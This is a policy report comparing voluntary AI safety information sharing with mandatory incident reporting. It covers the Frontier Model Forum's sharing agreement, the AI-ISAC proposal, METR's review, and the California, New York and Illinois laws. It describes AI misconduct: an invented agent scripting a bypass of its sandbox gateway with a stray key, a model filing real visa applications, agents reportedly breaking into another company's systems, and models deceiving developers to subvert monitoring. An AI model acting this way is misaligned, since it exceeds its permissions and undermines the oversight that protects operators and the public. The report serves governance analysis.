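# Safety information sharing and mandatory incident reporting in AI governance: how they differ and how to keep them apart

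## What information sharing and incident reporting are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) learn about faults and dangers in their systems that people outside the company need to know about. Information sharing and incident reporting are two ways to pass this knowledge on. Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among several parties who both give and receive it. Incident reporting is formal notification to a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Several US states and the European Union now require AI developers to report certain incidents, and some of the largest developers also exchange safety information under their own agreement. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity have used both for longer.

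An invented case shows how the two differ. A company is testing an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agent is repairing a piece of software in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with one monitored gateway to the internet. It finds an access key that an engineer left in a configuration file and writes a script that would use the key to open a connection around the gateway. An automated monitor flags the script and halts the agent before the script runs. No data leaves the company and no one is harmed.

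The company's engineers first save the logs, cancel the key and search their other test environments for keys left in the same way. Then the company has to decide whom to tell.

Other developers run similar agents in similar sandboxes, so the useful details to share with them are where the key was, how the agent found it, what the script looked like and which monitor caught it. They could then search their own systems for stray keys, test their own models on the same task and update their monitors to detect the script. They might also change their policies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a developer that updates its safety levels or its rules for scaling up capabilities after learning of a new capability or risk.

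An outside researcher would want rawer material, such as the full record of the agent's actions, the exact wording of the task and the number of runs without such behaviour. That number matters because one such script in ten runs is a different finding from one in ten thousand. The researcher would try to reproduce the behaviour, find its cause and perhaps publish the result.

A regulator's staff would ask which model was involved and whether the public already uses it. They would also ask when the company found out, which safeguard failed, which one held, and whether the company had promised that no agent could reach such a key. They could then decide whether the law required a report, ask for documents, compare the event with others or open an investigation. The regulator would need the company's name and the date, which the other developers could do without.

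### The Frontier Model Forum's definitions

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, sets out the distinction for AI. The Forum argues that people often use the three terms in the title interchangeably, and so build mechanisms that suit none of the three purposes.

The Forum defines information sharing as an ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers of the most capable AI, researchers, governments and civil society. Participants usually share in anticipation of future risks, without waiting for a particular event. Because each party both contributes and benefits, the exchange depends heavily on trust.

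Incident reporting is formal notification to a designated government body or authority that a safety or security incident meeting defined criteria has occurred. Information generally flows one way, from the reporting organisation to the authority, and the obligation to report usually comes from a law, regulation, order or agreement.

Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering. The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead it, under time pressure, and they may bring in outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies. In the invented case, the engineers' work on the key and the logs was incident response.

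The Forum compares the three along four dimensions:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among several parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security across the industry | Containment and repair |
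| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties |

The table has a few gaps. Its "actors" row for incident reporting lists those who receive reports but not the companies that file them. Civil society appears in the Forum's definition of information sharing but not in the table. More importantly, the table has no row for whether disclosure is compulsory or for the consequences a company can face for disclosing.

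The Frontier Model Forum is not a neutral party. According to its *Our mission* page, it is funded by fees from member firms, and representatives of those firms make up its operating board. The issue brief lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum describes itself as a non-profit that does not lobby, and in slides for a US government workshop two days after the brief, it added that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. But its members are the kind of company that reporting laws bind, and they would have less work and legal exposure if those laws stayed narrow.

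That interest matters more for the Forum's advice on how broad a reporting duty should be than for its terms. The basic distinction is older than the Forum. *Written Testimony of John S. Miller* (Miller, 2021), given on behalf of a technology trade association, made much the same distinction for cybersecurity. Both sources represent industry, and the boundaries look somewhat different outside it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that AI incidents be reported to an independent external body, which could be a government agency or a professional association. Under that proposal, the recipient of a mandatory report need not be a regulator.

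The term "incident report" can be confusing because public collections such as the AI Incident Database also use it for submissions they accept from anyone, often based on news coverage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates these from formal incident reporting.

### Compulsion and direction

The Forum's definitions pair voluntary disclosure with exchange among several parties, and compulsory disclosure with a one-way flow. These pairings are common, but all four combinations are possible, because whether a company must disclose information is separate from whether it receives any in return.

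The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets them voluntarily share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another.

Under the EU AI Act, disclosure is compulsory and one-way. The organisation responsible for an AI system must notify an authority of a "serious incident" by a deadline that depends on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the deadline is ten days where someone has died.

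People most easily overlook disclosure that is both voluntary and one-way. The Forum notes in passing that companies can report to regulators voluntarily, and it counts a developer's briefing to an agency on a new capability, or on early findings from red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses), as information sharing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, now encourages something similar. The ninth of its ten voluntary practices for developers is "Notify Government". In one real case, a model from the AI company Anthropic was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming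 a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

Information that developers must disclose can also flow in several directions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse event reporting, in which a central system collects incidents from "mandated or voluntary reporters" and the results help both regulators and industry coordinate their defences. A developer that must report to such a system may also learn from what others had to report, but it is not required to talk to its competitors.

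In the invented case, the company might mention the access key at a regular meeting with the regulator, along with other things it has learned that quarter. In the Forum's terms, that is information sharing, even if the regulator offers nothing in return. If the company instead sends a formal notice because the event met criteria in official guidance, it is making a voluntary incident report. The facts and the recipient could be the same in both cases, but the disclosures differ in what prompted them and what form they took.

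Separating whether a report is required from who receives it also clarifies some policy arguments. A company that opposes a legal duty to report incidents may still be willing to report them to the government voluntarily. A law that requires reports does not help other developers learn from incidents unless someone analyses the reports and passes on the lessons.

### Learning and oversight

Collective learning succeeds when someone who runs a similar system changes it before the same fault does damage there. The information shared therefore has to be technical and include embarrassing details, such as the forgotten key in the invented case, which is most of the lesson. It should go to people who can change a system or study one, and it hardly matters to them whose key it was. They want practices to change, and a fine for the company would add nothing to what they learn.

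Oversight serves people outside that exchange. Members of the public cannot inspect an AI company's test environment, so they rely on an authority to check that the company is controlling its risks and meeting its legal obligations. The authority needs to know which company was involved, when the incident happened, how severe it was and what has been done since. It also needs legal powers and independence from the company. Oversight is meant to have consequences, such as an order to fix a problem, a public warning or, in some cases, a penalty.

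Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first settle which decisions a cyber incident report is supposed to inform, because those decisions determine how soon it must arrive and what it must contain. Healey blames neglect of this question for the complicated US rules, under which 22 federal agencies require reports of cyber incidents and only three accept another agency's form.

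AI policy has not settled the question either. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems. A report could give enough detail for others to work out the cause, or it could just flag an event that deserves investigation. Existing templates differ accordingly. The European Commission asks for a likely cause at the start and the definitive one in a final report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers detailed categories of cause from the start, which helps people compare many incidents.

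The two purposes overlap. According to the California report, incident reports should promote continuous learning and narrow the gap between what industry and government know. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats learning after a report as something designers have to provide for, not an automatic result of collecting reports. So a regulator can teach, and a sharing group can make its members more accountable to one another, but each has to do extra work to serve the other purpose.

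### The claim that merging the channels reduces disclosure

The main argument for keeping the two channels apart is that it protects candour. The Forum holds that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Suppose that in the invented case anything the company told other developers could start a reporting deadline or reach the regulator as evidence. The company's lawyers would probably want to see each message first. Engineers who would have explained the forgotten key in a half-hour call might instead send one vague line about access controls three weeks later, or send nothing.

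This claim about how companies behave is plausible, but the Forum supplies no data for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers partial support, noting that organisations are unsure what liability they take on when they document and share incident information, which can discourage full reporting. But that uncertainty comes from unclear law, and clearer law might resolve it without separating the channels.

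In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", which broadly means that no one punishes honest mistakes, and requires the removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the regulation as a counterexample to the worry that fear of exposure leads to under-reporting. If that is right, how an authority treats the people who report may matter more than whether reporting is mandatory.

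The Forum's list also combines fears that need different remedies. Keeping a sharing group's information from the regulator could ease the fear of penalties, but it would not ease the fear of competitors, because they are the ones who receive the information in an industry sharing group. For AI, then, the claim that merging the channels reduces what people disclose is still a hypothesis. Older industries have had decades to try different arrangements, so their experience is the natural place to test it.

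### Terms for what must be disclosed and what protects it

A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but could have, or that came close to becoming an incident. Which events qualify therefore depends on how "incident" is defined. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. The invented event is best described as a near miss under that definition, because the monitor stopped the script before it opened the connection. If the script had opened the connection, the event would have been a control incident even if it harmed no one. The EU defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, so an agent's complete escape from its sandbox could still be only a near miss under EU law.

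A reporting threshold is the set of legal criteria an event must meet before a company has to report it. Some thresholds can be met without harm. In California, one criterion covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the invented agent had disguised its script to fool the monitor, the company's lawyers would have had to consider whether that criterion applied.

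A use limitation protects disclosed information by restricting what the recipient may do with it. For example, the Forum's members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, and a law can bar a regulator from using a report in enforcement.

A safe harbour protects people or companies from a penalty or liability if they disclose information under stated conditions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a safe harbour for AI in which firms that disclose near misses would receive liability protection or a "good faith" credit with the regulator.

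Legal privilege prevents the other side in a lawsuit from demanding a document or using it as evidence. It addresses a separate concern from punishment by regulators, because an injured person can still sue a company that an agency has promised not to punish.

De-identification means removing details that would reveal who made a report or which organisation it concerns. This takes more than deleting names. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that a rare combination of categories can identify an incident by itself, and the problem is worse in a small group. The Forum's first exchange had only six companies, so if a report described an unusual sandbox, the other five might be able to work out whose it was.

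## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025 is the fullest example of AI developers voluntarily sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

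The exchange started with material that was already public. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Anthropic had published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI had published reports on people misusing its models. The Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies to both. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what a formal agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed.

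### What the agreement covers

Information has to fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks are one example, and data poisoning, where someone corrupts the data a model learns from, is another.
- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
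- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The invented case of the agent and the forgotten access key falls only partly within the agreement's scope. An agent that writes a script to get around its gateway is evidence about autonomy. The forgotten key was an engineer's mistake in the company's own test environment, which is neither a flaw in the model nor an attack on it. The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope by saying that it brings together the teams already working on these risks and gives them information they can act on. That is a fair reason, but the engineer's mistake made the agent's workaround possible here, and other developers would want to hear about it.

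Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes. They may detect threats, monitor for misuse and odd behaviour, strengthen safeguards against known attacks, and look for security gaps in their own systems. They may also improve their evaluations, safety research, incident plans and internal safety policies. The ninth purpose is developing safer models, which includes generating synthetic data for further training where a model has a known safety gap.

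That last purpose is the closest to ordinary product work. A member might use better safety data to train a model to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones, an improvement customers would notice. The agreement allows only "safety-specific" changes to development, but the recipient initially decides which changes qualify. The Forum's public accounts don't identify anyone who checks those decisions or any penalty for a member that breaks the rule.

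The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law, but it has not published the details. A private contract can bind only the companies that sign it, so it would not normally stop a court or regulator with the right powers from demanding information that one member had shared with another.

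### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the main account of the agreement's first year, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

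In May the Frontier Model Forum went further and said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it described none of them. The claim is believable for jailbreaks, since a company can test another company's collection on its own models and see at once which ones work. There is little evidence to judge the claim for the other categories.

The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot compare its terms with what members do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as "unclear" in an assessment that cites material up to October 2025. The progress update has since named some kinds of material, but outsiders still do not know how many items members have shared, whether all six contribute, how quickly warnings reach other members or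 whether any member has held back something serious.

Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, because attackers could use a list of working jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme that sorts the results of biological safety tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private. A similar scheme for the agreement could make public the number of warnings sent in a year and the usual time between a warning and a fix, which would be of little use to an attacker. The Forum's board could ask for these figures, but all six of its members work for the signatories.

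Newer sources add little about the agreement's results. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that all six members are party to the agreement (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meserole called it a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to 31 July 2026, lists no later account of the information sharing, although the Forum promised in its May brief to give further updates "over the coming months".

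### Who is still outside

The Forum's definition of information sharing includes researchers, governments and civil society, but in practice it has run a pilot among its own members. In February it planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring "appropriate" sharing with governments.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. These conditions make trust easier, but they could exclude the companies that most need the warnings. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba must report unlawful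 content to their own authorities, but they are not members of the Forum either. If a jailbreak works on every company's models, a warning through the Forum reaches only six companies.

Meserole told Congress that many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had said it would notify the government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and that Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In each case, the company makes its own assessment before deciding what to tell the government.

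Members of the Forum share information about capabilities they have found in models that already exist. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues for sharing information earlier, so that governments can prepare for a powerful model and assess its risks before it arrives. The Forum's public description of the agreement does not cover training plans, and competitors would have commercial reasons not to share them.

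Independent researchers and civil society groups have even less access to the exchange. The Forum says it wants to distribute tools and resources more widely, including some that are too sensitive to publish. Researchers could find these useful, but they would receive finished products and have no established way to contribute their own questions or findings.

### Why a company might take more than it gives

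Voluntary sharing has a free-rider problem because a participant can benefit without doing its share of the work. Suppose a company finds a new jailbreak and needs ten days of engineers' time to write it up safely for the other five companies. The write-up saves each of them six days, or thirty in total, so sharing is worthwhile for the group. But the company that wrote it does all the work and saves no time itself. If every company therefore waits for the others to share, the exchange stops.

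More generally, if preparing a contribution costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of the other *n* − 1 members, sharing benefits the group whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. The contributor benefits only if it gets back more than *c*, for example through later contributions from the others or a lower chance of a disaster that damages the whole industry. Besides engineers' time, *c* includes the harm to the contributor from revealing a weakness to its competitors and perhaps saving them money that they then spend on competing with it.

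A small group helps limit free-riding, because six companies that deal with one another repeatedly can notice who never contributes and share less with them. The Forum's requirement that members intend to contribute also helps. But the agreement is voluntary, and its limits on use address only the fear that recipients will exploit what they receive. The progress update reports that member firms have shared information but not how much each shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are free-riding.

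Sharing privately may still be easier than publishing. In an online discussion titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send sensitive safety work to other labs even when they wouldn't let them publish it, because the risk of bad publicity is lower. This is a plausible guess about how companies behave. Companies could then use a private channel instead of publishing, which would give competitors more information and the public less.

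### The antitrust risk

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or limit what they sell. Exchanging sensitive commercial information can be evidence of such an agreement, and can itself be unlawful if it weakens competition. Private talks about unreleased models among six of the largest AI companies are the kind of exchange that worries antitrust lawyers.

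Suppose one company tells the rest that its next model gives useful help with designing pathogens, and that it will add a filter before the launch in May. The other companies can then test their own models for the same ability, which is the purpose of sharing. But they have also learned when a rival plans to launch its model and something about what it can do. If all six then agree to delay their launches until they have similar filters, the public may be safer, but the companies have agreed to hold back products from the market.

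Companies can reduce the legal risk by leaving dates, prices and customers out of a warning and by each deciding alone what to do with it. This also limits what the exchange can achieve, because some safety measures work only if everyone adopts them together, and competitors have the most reason to fear agreeing on those measures.

More than a year after the signing, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls can restrict sharing sensitive technical knowledge with foreigners. Meserole also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. The request for guidance suggests that the Forum's own arrangements have not settled what companies may legally share. It does not prove that fear of antitrust law has stopped any particular warning, since companies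 always have reason to want more legal protection.

The same worry exists outside AI. A former US advisory council for critical infrastructure offered liability protections that gave executives the confidence to discuss incidents as a group. *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from the health sector's sharing body, Health-ISAC, reports that the council's replacement lacks these protections and that Health-ISAC's security chief wants the government to address the resulting legal exposure. US cybersecurity law has offered an antitrust exemption for exchanging cyber threat data, but a finding about pathogens seems unlikely to qualify.

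### Copying by Chinese competitors

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. It becomes adversarial when someone does it on a large scale against the stronger model's terms of service. According to Bloomberg's sources, the companies were trying to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors.

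Meserole argues that this work matters for safety because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copy might help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can use it and the original developer cannot intervene. Meserole also cites national security, arguing that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development and that state-linked groups could use the resulting models against the United States.

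City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the same exchange as an effort to protect the companies' commercial edge from rivals that are eroding their pricing power. The two readings can both be true, because a cheap copy reduces what the companies can charge for models they spent enormous sums on, whether or not the copy is dangerous.

The same information can serve both safety and commercial interests. A record of accounts that sent a model millions of similar questions helps to stop people from making copies of the model, whether those copies are unsafe or just cheap. If copying through such accounts counts as unauthorised access, it fits the agreement's "threats" category, and using the record to detect more of these accounts fits the permitted uses. A rule that allows use "solely for safety and security purposes" therefore does little to separate safety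 motives from commercial ones here.

If a competitor distilled a model and kept every safeguard, most of the safety argument would disappear, leaving the commercial argument and the one about foreign rivals. How the companies use the information also matters. When each company blocks accounts that break its own terms, it is defending its own service. If the companies agreed on which customers to refuse, or discussed how much the copies had forced them to cut prices, the exchange would become commercial and carry serious antitrust risk. Meserole testified that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable", so the Forum evidently does not regard the legal position as clear.

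The case also fits the account of free-riding, because every company whose model is copied loses money and so has its own reason to contribute what it knows. The companies' cooperation on copying does not show that they share information as readily about a flaw that embarrasses only the company reporting it.

### The proposed AI sharing centre

Interest in a wider exchange is strong. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security services to AI labs. The item they ranked combines threat intelligence with incident reports, so it is unclear which of the two the experts valued more. The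 paper also calls for governments to give labs classified intelligence about threats, which no agreement among companies can supply.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in sectors such as health and information technology already use similar centres to share warnings about cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to new malware or weaknesses in AI models.

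Progress has been slow. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that several agencies were reviewing a draft plan. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that Andersen knew of no completion date and spoke of an "ongoing policy dialogue". He also said the government wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to create a parallel group later. In a sense industry had already created one, since the Forum's members signed their agreement four months before the Action Plan appeared.

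IT-ISAC and the Forum have both argued against creating a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* says existing centres should handle AI threats, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch". They may well be right about speed, but both organisations run channels that a new centre could displace. Meserole's preferred channels also let the Forum's members decide who joins their exchange.

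The government has since put its public effort into a clearinghouse with a narrower subject than the Forum's. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), described a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found. The group was set up under a presidential order of June 2026. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, and that it was already receiving threat intelligence. Gold Eagle covers a flaw that an AI system finds in a hospital's software, but it does not seem to cover an AI agent's attempt to leave its own sandbox.

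CISA's role in the government's plans has become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported in November that the agency was absent from public discussions of a new White House task force on AI. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. A CISA official had been reporting on the AI-ISAC, so it is unclear whether the centre will ever open.

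### Outside evaluators

A developer can also show sensitive material to an independent evaluator that tests its models or checks its safety claims. The evaluator need not be a competitor, which removes much of the antitrust problem, and it can publish its judgement without publishing the evidence.

On 20 October 2026 METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's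 methods would detect a higher risk.

METR drew partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers still cannot examine the examples, but they know that an outside group has seen them and what it concluded. No outside group has done the same for the Forum's agreement, and the claim of "concrete" improvements comes only from the organisation that runs the exchange.

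This kind of sharing depends on the developer's consent and on what its staff believe they may say. Earlier that month, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

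The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts conflict over why OpenAI acted, but parts of both could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something company policy forbids. A company can also enforce a genuine confidentiality rule in a way that makes other employees afraid to talk to evaluators at all. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot judge whether the employee broke the policy or whether dismissal was proportionate.

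Employees who still work with evaluators may find it hard to know what they are allowed to share. A written agreement could state what material an evaluator may see, who may send it and whom to ask when in doubt. If the limits stay vague, cautious employees will share less, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

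## Mandatory AI incident reporting in US states and the European Union

The Forum's members learn about one another's weaknesses only when a developer agrees to share them, and METR saw what Anthropic had withheld from the public only because Anthropic agreed to show it. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union instead require developers to report certain events. As of early December 2026, California's law is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU can already enforce its rule for the most capable general-purpose models but has postponed its rule for high-risk systems.

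The US has no federal equivalent of the state laws on AI incident reporting. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other federal and state rules cover some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules protect investors and customers, so they may not cover an agent that deceives its developer without harming either group. Lawmakers have debated stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI said its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

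### Who must report in the three states

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed that text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording.

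All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

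Every frontier developer must report incidents, whether or not it is large, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. For example, a start-up that has used investors' money to train a very large model, and has little revenue so far, must report an incident but would pay no fine under these laws if it did not. A summary of the California law by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrongly limits the duty to large developers.

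### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
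- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes harm from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not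 count as property damage.

Every category except deception requires harm that has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model and nobody is hurt, the company does not have to report the theft to any of the three states, even though it has lost control of who can use the model and for what. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 uses a wider definition, which covers theft of weights even if the only resulting harm is property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change what the company must report.

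The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed, and it is hard to apply. In the hypothetical case of the forgotten access key, the agent wrote its script openly, so there was no deception and nothing to report. If it had disguised the script, the exception for evaluations would not have applied, because the agent was doing an ordinary repair job. The question would then be whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which none of the three laws defines. The company could argue that a script caught in a sandbox does not demonstrate an increased risk of mass casualties. A regulator could answer that a model able to hide from its monitor is already closer to evading human control. Both readings are consistent with the wording, and the company makes the first decision about whether to report.

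The exception for evaluations also leaves a good deal unreported, because a developer is likely to find deception in tests designed to provoke it. Merken and Scarcella list alarming behaviour discovered in testing among the gaps in US disclosure rules. The exception does have a sensible purpose, since a developer that had to report every deception it provoked in a test might run fewer tests.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

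| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
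| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a developer in any of the three states has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois has delayed some of its other rules, but not its incident reporting duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers need not publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

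When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how many days it lasts. For example, a company's engineers might find logs on a Monday suggesting that a loss of control over one of its models caused an injury at a customer's factory, then take nine days to confirm it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on the ninth day and has another 15 days to report. In New York and Illinois, the report was due that first Thursday if the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred.

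The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The official form must also ask whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The laws do not require the developer to give the cause, the safeguard that failed, the number of people hurt or the steps taken since. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. New York's office can make rules requiring more information after an incident. Without such rules, a report that met only the legal minimum would alert a state to an event but leave out most of what an investigator or another developer would need.

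Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits based on a breach of their acts. Neither act stops an injured person from suing under other law, because both leave existing rights and remedies in place.

### New York's portal

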